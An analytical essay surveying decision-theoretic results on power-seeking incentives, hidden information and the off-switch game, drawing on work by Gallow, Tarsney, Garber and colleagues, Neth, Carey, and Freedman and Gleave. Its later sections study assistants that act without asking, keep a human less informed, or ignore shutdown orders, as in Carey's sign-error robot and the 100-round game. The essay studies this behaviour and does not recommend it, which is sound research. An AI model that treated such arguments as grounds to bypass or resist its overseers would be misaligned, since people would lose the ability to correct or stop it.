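Gallow and Tarsney both draw an agent's goals at random, without using an MDP. Gallow assumes from the start that the agent can care about its own choices. In what he calls a grand-world decision, no outcome of one act is also an outcome of another, so an agent can value the same prize differently depending on how it got it. He thinks real decisions are like this, and notes that Turner and colleagues assume otherwise. He draws the value of each outcome independently, from distributions that are symmetric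 around the same average.

Under these assumptions, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one, whatever their consequences. If there are $n$ acts, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being the best, because it has an even chance against each rival and beating one makes it more likely to beat the others. If an agent has three acts to choose from and one would destroy it, that act has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best.

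With three or more acts, though, the probabilities need not be equal. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value across agents is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results. An act whose value varies more is more often the best of the group, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the three acts are chosen with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and improving one's own intelligence may well leave more.

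The bias towards keeping choices open, mentioned in the first section, appears in a simple game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. There are ten prizes, their values are drawn from the same distribution, and the agent can't refuse the last one. The first prize is the best 10 per cent of the time, so the agent waits on the first day with 90 per cent probability. This is the scaling rule with $n = 9$. Gallow finds the same bias in agents that commit to a whole plan at the start and in agents that predict their own later choices and plan around them.

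This bias survives in Gallow's model but vanished from the pixel environment, even though both allow the agent to care about its actions. The difference is that in Gallow's game, taking a prize ends the agent's choices and so leads to only one outcome. If the agent instead kept pressing useless buttons for the rest of the ten days and could care which ones it pressed, taking the first prize would also lead to many outcomes, and the advantage of waiting could disappear.

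Gallow's third bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose $a$ or $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Keeping its desires is best if at least one of the two outcomes it could then reach is better than the outcome of changing them. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, that happens two-thirds of the time.

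None of these biases guarantees survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death and face the same choice again if it lives. A random agent that commits to a plan is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. The number of choices on each side would be different if the safe option also led to further choices. Gallow also warns that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

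Tarsney assumes less about how goals are distributed. His three conditions, given in the first section, allow a random agent to find almost every outcome excellent, or almost every outcome terrible. He works with finite decision trees and defines power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes an agent can bring about. The first section gave his result for a position that offers every lottery another position does, and more. The agent chooses such a position with probability 1 if, starting from any lottery in the weaker position, the stronger one also lets it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

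Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither condition applies. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can cover all such choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where it can make the good outcome more likely and get 1/2 instead of 1/3. Distributions close to either pattern meet all of Tarsney's conditions, so nobody can say which position a random agent will probably choose without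 knowing more about its goals.

Gallow's symmetric distributions leave out this kind of variation. If we draw the four values his way, ruling out an outcome is better whenever the two middle values add up to more than the highest and lowest do, which by symmetry happens half the time. The same issue arose in the previous section, where taking candy immediately beat waiting when most rewards were close to the maximum. POWER can rank every state only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions.

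Tarsney sets aside agents that like or dislike particular actions for their own sake, such as an agent with an aversion to seeking power. He doubts that these preferences would change which position the agent is more likely to choose, because if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. His argument holds for a single bonus or penalty on the act of taking power, at least when the more powerful position includes everything the other offers, but it fails if the agent can also value every later action in any combination, as the pixel environment shows.

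Every agent of Tarsney's kind ranks what he calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, at least as high as any other position. Real agents won't have it, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Whether power is worth pursuing depends on the chance of success and on what the agent can expect without trying. If its best outcome is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and it can expect $v$ without trying, then trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than $v$. An agent that expects 0.3 would try even with a 40% chance of success, while one that expects 0.95 would need a chance above 95%.

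Tarsney concludes that the convergence results are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He thinks they may be relatively uninformative about what an agent will do in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

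## Are options still worth keeping when the state is hidden?

The theorems about POWER and permuted rewards assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, but robots seldom do. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes a robot whose sensors report a corridor, an open room or a T-junction, and are sometimes wrong. Two corridors on different floors may also look identical, even though the robot should turn left in one and right in the other. If it treats each sensor reading as the state, it has to turn the same way in both.

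In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020), Turner listed the assumptions he had dropped from his earliest results. The results now covered stochastic environments and agents that discount future reward, but they still required the environment to be finite and fully observable.

### Turning beliefs into states

A POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation model to an MDP, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) set out. The observation model $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to the hidden state $s'$. The agent starts with a belief $b$, which gives each hidden state a probability. Once it has taken action $a$ and observed $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

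$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability, and the denominator is the total probability of observing $o$, which makes the new belief sum to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs can serve as the states of an MDP. The agent always knows its own belief, and nothing in this new MDP is hidden from it. If $\rho(b,a)$ is the average reward over the hidden states that the belief covers, the best value available from a belief is

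$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief for each possible observation. The conversion assumes that the agent knows $T$ and $O$.

The old theorem needs a finite list of states, which is one obstacle to applying it to beliefs. A problem with $n$ hidden states has a continuous space of beliefs, described by $n-1$ free numbers (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). For the coffee robot, which is unsure whether its off-switch is live, the belief is a single number, the probability that the switch is live. If the lamp keeps indicating a dead switch, and its errors are independent, that probability keeps falling, from 0.5 to 0.2, then to about 0.06 and 0.015, without ever reaching 0. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that they did not see how to apply their main theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

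This obstacle is less serious than it seems because an agent with finitely many actions and observations can reach only finitely many beliefs from a known starting belief in a fixed number of steps.

The more serious obstacle, described in the first section, is that a belief's reward is an average over the hidden states it covers, so nobody can set it freely. Suppose someone assigns a reward of 1 to being certain the switch is live, 1 to being certain it is dead, and 0 to an even split. No reward function over live and dead switches produces this, because the even split would get the average of 1 and 1, which is 1. The permutation argument would count many such impossible goals if it were applied directly to beliefs.

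### An example with a blind agent

The argument can still work if we count lotteries over hidden states instead of beliefs. One worked example applies a theorem from a then-unpublished draft by Turner, which later appeared in his paper with Tadepalli. The theorem covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. An optimal agent in a POMDP follows such a rule, because each of its plans leads to a lottery over hidden states, and the plan's value is the average reward under that lottery.

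The example has nine hidden states, six of them final, and two actions. There is only one possible observation, so the agent learns nothing from observing. Transitions between hidden states still involve chance, but the agent's belief changes in a completely predictable way.

To see why the theorem can apply to an environment of this kind, suppose one first move lets the agent choose between two lotteries, each with 70:30 odds over its own pair of final states. The other first move leads to a single 70:30 lottery over a third pair. Swapping the third pair with either of the others turns the single lottery into one of the two, so the larger set of lotteries contains two copies of the smaller one. If only final states carry reward, the scaling rule from the previous section implies that the move offering the choice is at least as good as the other under at least two-thirds of the permuted variants.

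The worked POMDP example does not prove the general case, because it relies on a symmetry built into the environment. If the single lottery had 60:40 odds, no relabelling would match it with either of the others, and the theorem would not apply.

### Two levers with and without labels

A simpler case shows how hidden information can reverse the result. A robot can shut down and receive reward $z$ from then on, or stay on and pull one of two levers. The levers lead permanently to different outcomes, one with reward $x$ and the other with reward $y$.

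If the robot knows which lever is which, staying on is worth the larger of $x$ and $y$. As with the two permanent jobs, staying on is then best in four of the six assignments of any three different rewards. If the robot can't tell the levers apart, each is equally likely to lead to either outcome, so pulling either one is worth $(x+y)/2$. With rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, staying on is then best in only two of the six assignments. Each row below covers two of the six, since the rewards behind the levers can be swapped.

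| Reward for shutdown | Rewards behind the levers | Best choice with labels | Best choice without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 1 | Stay on (worth 1) | Stay on (worth 0.95) |
| 0.9 | 0 and 1 | Stay on (worth 1) | Shut down (staying on is worth 0.5) |
| 1 | 0 and 0.9 | Shut down (staying on is worth 0.9) | Shut down (staying on is worth 0.45) |

The reversal depends on the rewards. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, staying on is best in four assignments even without labels, because an even chance of 0 or 1 is better than a certain 0.1. Ignorance therefore removes the guarantee that held for every set of three different rewards, but it doesn't always favour shutdown.

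The example also shows how treating beliefs as ordinary states goes wrong. After pulling the left lever, the robot has one belief about how the wiring and the outcome go together, and after pulling the right lever it has another. Someone who counted these as two separate outcomes would conclude that staying on is best in four of the six assignments, as before. But the two beliefs have the same expected reward whatever $x$ and $y$ are, so they can't count as two options. If $b$ is the robot's probability that the left lever leads to $x$, its best available value is

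$$V(b) = \max\{\,z,\;\; b\,x + (1-b)\,y,\;\; (1-b)\,x + b\,y\,\}$$

and the three rewards fix this value for every one of the infinitely many possible beliefs.

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on yields 2/3 on average with labels and 1/2 without. Shutdown also yields 1/2 on average, so without labels staying on has no average advantage. Labels therefore add 1/6 to the average reward of a robot that always stays on. They add less for a robot that can also shut down, because it can avoid the levers when both are bad. That robot averages 3/4 with labels and 31/48 without, a difference of 5/48, or about 0.10.

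The robot can reach both outcomes whether or not it can read the labels. If it can read them, one policy leads to $x$ and another to $y$, but if it can't, every policy gives the same even chance of each, so counting reachable states overstates its options. Its options should instead be counted as the different lotteries its policies can produce, given what it will know when it acts.

Partial information gives an intermediate result. Suppose a sign beside the levers points to the better one with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 1/2. Following the sign is worth $(1+p)/3$ on average, or 0.6 if the sign is right 80 per cent of the time. When the levers lead to 0 and 1 and shutdown is worth 0.9, staying on is best only if $p$ is above 0.9. The same calculation applies to the robot that sometimes ended up in the wrong job, in the section on fully observed states. That robot could do nothing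 about the chance of ending up in the wrong job, whereas a robot that doesn't know which lever is which may be able to find out.

It may not even need a sign. Suppose it can pull a lever, see where it leads, and switch at the next step if it would rather have the other. Its average reward per step, with discount factor $\gamma$, is then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{x+y}{2} + \gamma \max(x,y)$$

If the levers give rewards of 0 and 1 and shutdown gives 0.9, staying on is best when $\gamma$ is above 0.8. The original case was unfavourable to staying on partly because the agent could not undo its first pull, whereas a patient agent that can undo its mistakes loses little by not knowing the state at the start.

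### When information is worth having

Knowing the labels raises the value of staying on by $|x-y|/2$. This helps with every goal that ranks one outcome above the other and hurts none. Survival is less widely useful, because there are always some goals for which shutdown is best. So when the state is hidden, gathering information becomes an intermediate step shared by agents with very different goals.

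The general result is older than the literature on AI incentives. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, calls this the Value of Information Theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson's neglected 1931 paper.

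Suppose an agent can choose one of the acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$ now, or first see the result of an experiment, which will be one of $e_1, \dots, e_m$. If it chooses now, it must pick one act for every possible result. If it waits, it can pick the best act for each result:

$$\max_j \sum_k P(e_k)\, EU(A_j \mid e_k) \;\leq\; \sum_k P(e_k) \max_j EU(A_j \mid e_k)$$

Here $EU(A_j \mid e_k)$ is the expected utility of act $A_j$ given result $e_k$. The right-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. It is strictly larger unless one act is best for every result with positive probability. No single lever is best for both possible wirings, so the labels are valuable to any robot that cares which outcome it gets and would otherwise pull a lever blindly.

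Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and expect to do both after it has looked. Looking must also carry no penalty, and it must not affect which acts are available or how well they turn out. Suppose the labels are behind a panel, and opening it has a 30 per cent chance of disabling both levers and leaving the robot with a reward of 0. With uniform rewards, a robot that has decided to stay on then gets about 0.47 on average by opening the panel, and 0.5 by pulling a lever blindly. Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that such exceptions always involve a hidden penalty for learning, which the agent can weigh against the benefit. This explanation fits the panel well enough, but it is less clear that it fits cases involving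 other people, who may act differently once they learn what the agent knows, or may hold information that it lacks (as in the off-switch game).

Good's result also measures the benefit by the agent's own probabilities. If the robot trusts labels that someone has swapped, reading them is still the right decision by its own probabilities, but it will pull the worse lever every time and get 1/3 on average, less than if it had never looked.

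*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a theorem that an agent which performs close to optimally on a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The theorem still holds when the agent's policy depends only on its observations, which in one example include a reading that means it has failed to detect its state. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the environment can return to an earlier point, so that they can probe the same agent repeatedly. They show that approximate resets are enough, with only a small, bounded error. If competence across many goals requires a predictive model, an agent that lacks one has something to gain from acquiring it, whichever of those goals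 it has, though neither result shows that an agent will go out of its way to learn more.

### Keeping options for a single goal

Hidden information can also give an agent a reason to keep its options open that doesn't depend on counting goals. A commenter on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggested that an agent with one fixed goal could still find powerful states useful because it is uncertain, much as money helps people handle unexpected events.

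Suppose a robot's only goal is to repair a coffee machine. The fault is equally likely to be in the pump or the heater, and the robot can't look inside until tomorrow. Today it can spend its whole budget on a pump, or keep the money and buy the right part after looking. If the shop will still have both parts tomorrow, keeping the money raises the chance of a repair from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

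Thorstad's objection to permuting an agent's values doesn't apply here, because the uncertainty is the robot's own and already affects its choice. But the argument covers fewer cases than the theorems were meant to. It applies only if the information arrives while the options are still open and could change the decision. A robot that already knows the pump is broken gains nothing by waiting. And the argument favours staying on only if the robot might learn something that would make staying on better than shutdown.

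POWER can similarly be read as describing a single agent that is uncertain about its own reward function. Suppose the agent treats that function as a random draw from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and will learn it before its next move. The POWER of a state is then the average future reward the agent expects from there. If the agent will never learn its reward function, the best it can do is maximise the average reward function. With independent uniform rewards, that average is 1/2 in every state, so no state is better than another. The agent therefore has reason to seek high-POWER states only if it expects to learn its reward function.

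### Reversible worlds

So far, hiding information has weakened the case for keeping options open. But it can also strengthen it, because of how much a full description of the world records.

In the exchange about action logs, the critic suggested that time-reversible physics could replace a log. This works only if the exact present state determines both the previous state and the agent's last action, so that two different histories never lead to the same state. Reversibility alone doesn't ensure this, because on a reversible grid, moving left and then right leads to the same square as moving right and then left. The two histories stay distinct only if something else, such as heat from the motors, records the order.

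Suppose someone disconnects the robot's motors, but each of its four possible commands still leaves a slightly different pattern of heat in its processor. The disconnected robot has as many possible futures as a working one, just as the robot locked in a box did. If goals can assign any reward to any exact state, the bias towards staying in working order disappears, as it did for goals over action-observation histories.

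A finite MDP cannot keep all histories apart forever, because the number of possible states would have to grow fourfold at every step. The physical world can hold far more traces of the past, so a very detailed model of it could keep histories apart for as long as any plan lasts.

If the robot's goal depends only on what an ordinary camera shows, the strong bias towards staying in working order returns, because the camera doesn't record the heat.

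In that argument, the camera limits both what the robot sees and what its goal can be about. If it limits only what the robot sees, and the goal can still depend on the exact state, the bias needn't return. Each sequence of commands then leads to a lottery over exact states, and the disconnected robot has as many of these lotteries as the working one.

The bias returns in a weaker form if losing its motors also makes the robot blind. Suppose the world contains one hidden fact with two equally likely values, and the robot will give one last command, chosen from two. The fact and the command together determine the final state, so there are four possible final states if the robot is working and four others if it is disconnected, all with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A working robot sees the fact before choosing the better command, and earns an average reward of 2/3. A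 blind, disconnected robot must choose the same command whatever the fact is, and earns an average of 37/60, or about 0.62. If the disconnected robot can still see the fact, it also averages 2/3, and staying in working order has no advantage.

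## Will an assistant accept shutdown when it and the human know different things?

In the off-switch game, the human has the information the assistant lacks, whereas in the earlier examples it was somewhere in the world, such as behind a panel or inside a coffee machine. The assistant and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it is, and the assistant can use her knowledge only by letting her decide.

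### Why waiting pays in the original game

Let $U$ be the value to the human of the action the assistant is considering, where switching off is worth 0. The assistant doesn't know $U$, so its estimate combines cases in which the action helps with cases in which it hurts:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$$

$G$ is the expected benefit from the good cases and $L$ is the expected harm from the bad ones, so acting at once is worth $G - L$. A rational human who knows $U$ approves the action only when it helps, which makes waiting worth $G$. The advantage of waiting over the better of acting and switching off is therefore

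$$\Delta = G - \max(G-L,\,0) = \min(G, L)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action might help and might hurt. In the kitchen example from the first section, $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 4, so waiting is worth 4 more than acting.

As the previous section noted, an agent that will never learn its reward function can simply maximise the average one. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in the off-switch game the agent can learn from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative.

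The advantage of asking first shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. There is a 90 per cent chance that she wants it, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 10 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case it is worth −5 on average. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5.

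If Rob were certain that Alice wanted the hotel, $L$ would be 0 and he would gain nothing by asking. Any chance of her refusing by mistake would then make asking worse than booking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent begins to have an incentive to resist human intervention at this point, when it treats its goal as settled and the intervention as interference with no corrective value.

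The proof assumes that the assistant and the human share one payoff, and that the human chooses rationally and knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. It also assumes that asking her does not reduce the payoff and that the game ends after one decision.

### When both sides have private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. The game begins with a random state $S$. The human observes $O^H$ and the assistant observes $O^A$, and either of them may still be unsure of the state. The assistant then acts, switches itself off, or waits. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or stops it. Both receive a payoff of $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't.

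Each player's policy can depend only on its own observation. Garber and colleagues look for an optimal policy pair, meaning one policy for the assistant and one for the human that together earn the highest expected payoff. They assume that the human is rational and that both players know the rules.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. She knows the version but not the type of code, and the assistant knows the type of code but not the version. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

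| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1.

Her decisions are reasonable given what she knows, but they are wrong whenever the code is legacy. She stops it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The assistant can see that the code is legacy, so it does better to run that code without asking. This gains 3 on version 1.0 and changes nothing on version 2.0. If it continues to wait when the code is modern, the expected payoff is

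$$\tfrac14(3 - 1 + 0 + 5) = \tfrac74$$

Garber and colleagues state that this is the only optimal policy pair. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a rational human even though it aims only to maximise her payoff. Such bypassing is impossible in the 2017 game.

The problem would disappear if the assistant could tell her which type of code it had. She would then make the right decision in all four cases, the expected payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always wait.

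### Giving the decision to the better-informed side

The original theorem still holds in a more general form. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the human's observation reveals. In that case, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits.

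If the human knows everything the assistant knows, then for any pair of policies she can work out what the assistant would have done and produce the same result herself, so leaving every decision to her never makes the outcome worse. The same argument applies to an assistant that knows everything she knows. Neither of them has to know the full state. In the 2017 game, the human knows her own preferences and the assistant has no information of its own, so the assistant can always wait.

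The result is less reassuring when the assistant knows more than the human about everything, including what she wants. The assistant then has no reason to wait for her decision, and it has a reason not to wait if she might make a mistake.

### Why more information can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues use a variant of the File Deletion Game to show that the assistant does not always wait more often as the human learns more. The variant has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

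| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

First suppose the human can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she stops it. If it begins with 2, she lets it run. With type A code, waiting for her decision earns a total of 3 over the three versions, and running the code without asking earns $1 - 2 + 3 = 2$. With type B code, the totals are 3 and 1. The assistant therefore always waits, and the expected payoff is $(3+3)/6 = 1$.

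Now suppose she can see the full version number. If she stops the code only on version 1.0, she prevents the crash there and allows type B code on version 1.1, so waiting with type B code earns a total of 6. With type A code, the same rule blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Waiting with type A code therefore earns 1, while running it without asking earns 2. So the assistant runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B, for an expected payoff of $(2+6)/6 = 4/3$. If it always waited, their highest possible expected payoff would be 7/6.

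Better observations for either player, or more messages between them, cannot lower the best available payoff in these games. They can make the assistant wait more or less often, because the optimal policies may change.

Taking information away from the assistant can also make it wait less often. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a program. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Fixing them is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart fixes the bugs without asking when there are many and asks otherwise. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" must either act in both cases or ask in both. Summed over those two levels and both types of programmer, acting gives a payoff of 8 and asking gives 7,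 so the assistant now asks only when there are few bugs. Its expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Limited communication can have a similar effect. Suppose the assistant has three possible observations but can send only two different messages. If it waits after all three, at least one message has to cover two of them. If it acts without asking after one observation, it can use a separate message for each of the others. In one of their examples, the assistant always waits when it can send no information, acts alone after one observation when it has two messages, and always waits again when it has three. (With the payoffs they print for two messages, always waiting does equally well, at 39/4, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.)

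Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can still make the assistant wait less when the human infers nothing from its behaviour. Giving such a human more information can even lower the expected payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

The examples show that no general rule links better information to more deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often informing people backfires in practice.

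### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off-switch. They also analyse a human who makes mistakes at random, but less often when more is at stake. If the assistant expects its proposed action to be good, it acts without consulting her when it is confident enough and she is unreliable enough.

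A simple version of this trade-off uses $G$ and $L$ again. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$. If acting is at least as good as switching off, waiting beats acting when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the kitchen example, the threshold is 0.4, so the assistant should wait if she is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

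Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. If she wrongly stops good actions with probability $\varepsilon_+$ and wrongly allows bad ones with probability $\varepsilon_-$, waiting beats acting when

$$(1-\varepsilon_-)\,L > \varepsilon_+\,G$$

The left side is the expected harm she prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit she blocks. Wängberg and colleagues show that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each case. The assistant's beliefs can otherwise take any form.

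They reach this result by treating a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that a human who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. This objection doesn't affect the formula, because with only two options, choosing the worse one by mistake has the same result as choosing it on purpose. Their more serious objection is that the assistant in this model never learns the human's preferences, although learning them is supposed to be the point of the game.

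Benavoli and colleagues propose a version in which the human first reveals some preferences and the robot learns her utility function from them. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational human. If her rationality is limited, it stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility, so a single best guess isn't enough. They also show that people can look irrational merely because they have to choose between options they find incomparable. Such a person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that reads this as error has less reason to defer to her.

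### Neth's objection

Neth argues that the off-switch game doesn't guarantee deference even when the human knows exactly what she wants. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie to Rob or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, asking about the hotel is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2 per cent.

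With an error rate of 2 per cent, a "no" from Alice would leave Rob about 84 per cent sure that she didn't want the hotel. Rob would book it anyway, because a booking she wants gains 45 on average and one she doesn't want loses only 5.

Good's theorem, covered in the previous section, still holds here, since Rob never expects to do worse by hearing Alice's answer and then making its own choice. But if Rob defers, it can't book after hearing "no". At an error rate of 2 per cent, listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not listening, while deferring is worth slightly less. Neth concludes that the link between valuing information and deferring is weaker than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest.

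Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer in such a case if its initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help because designers find it hard to write down what people want. If deference depends on the assistant's initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that was confident enough that we would approve might go ahead without asking.

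Such an assistant would have to estimate the loss $L$ in the formula $L/(G+L)$ correctly. If it gives serious weight to the possibility of a very large loss, its $L$ is large and it will ask even people who often make mistakes. It may not ask at all if it underestimates the harm people would see in an orange sky, because its $L$ is then small.

Neth also argues that some agents would not value learning, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent may also fail to update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth has shown elsewhere that even a small doubt about one's own updating makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

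This is enough to refute a guarantee, but it does not show how common those situations are. The argument from misleading answers is stronger because it quantifies how reliable the human has to be. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible.

### When the assistant has the wrong payoff

So far, the assistant has been unsure of the human's payoff but has always considered the true payoff possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes the assistant rule out the true payoff. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games, including the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the human knows.

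In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. At one point on the risky route, the human can tell the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error, which would make the robot value the risky route at either 2 or 54.

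A faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but continuing is best in every case it considers. Its $L$ is 0, so it ignores her order to shut down. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and the risky route is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

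Carey compares this with a robot programmed to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can order it to take the safe route, and to shut down if it takes the risky one anyway. The payoff is 1 when the reward function is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the risky route's payoff without passing the point where the human can stop it, a robot with an incorrect reward function will go around that point and the loss will return.

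Uncertainty about the human's goals therefore helps only if the robot gives some probability to the true goals. If it had also allowed for a sign error, its $L$ would have been positive and it could have had a reason to listen to the human.

### Costly questions and repeated rounds

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the assumptions that asking has no downside and that the game lasts for one round. If asking lowers the payoff by $c$ and the human answers rationally, the assistant should ask only when $\min(G,L)$ is greater than $c$. Rob gains 0.5 by asking about the hotel, so it would book without asking if the interruption lowered Alice's payoff by more than 0.5. The paper also describes a household robot that would be very safe but practically useless, because it asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or touches a cushion.

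Repeated rounds create a different problem. Suppose the game lasts for 100 rounds and the robot can take action $a$, worth −1 each time, or action $b$, worth 1 each time. In the first round, the robot proposes $a$ and the human tells it to shut down. The robot infers that $a$ isn't worth doing, but it knows nothing about $b$ and has 99 rounds left. If it thinks $b$ is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, it stays on, because ignoring the order and proposing $b$ in the next round has an expected value of 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0.

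Freedman and Gleave show that a small change to the game fixes this. If the human can also reply "wait", meaning that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on, the robot can infer from an order to shut down that she sees nothing worth staying on for. The fix still requires her to answer correctly, which is harder when she has to judge long plans. Breaking the plans into small steps means asking her more questions, each of which is a burden.

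A long game also gives the assistant time to become certain. In a comment on the post, Gleave notes that an AI that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. For example, if it is wrongly certain that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change that belief.

There are also positive results for repeated games. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent can't gain from acting more autonomously at the human's expense, but designers have to build those conditions into how the agent and human interact.

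### Acting without asking and disabling the switch

The off-switch game has a single move for bypassing the human, which covers both running a program without asking and disabling the off-switch. Benavoli and colleagues note that a decision not to defer "can be interpreted as evading interruptibility". But an agent can act without asking and still accept shutdown. The household robot that stops asking about mugs still shuts down when someone tells it to, while the robot in the 100-round game refuses a direct order.

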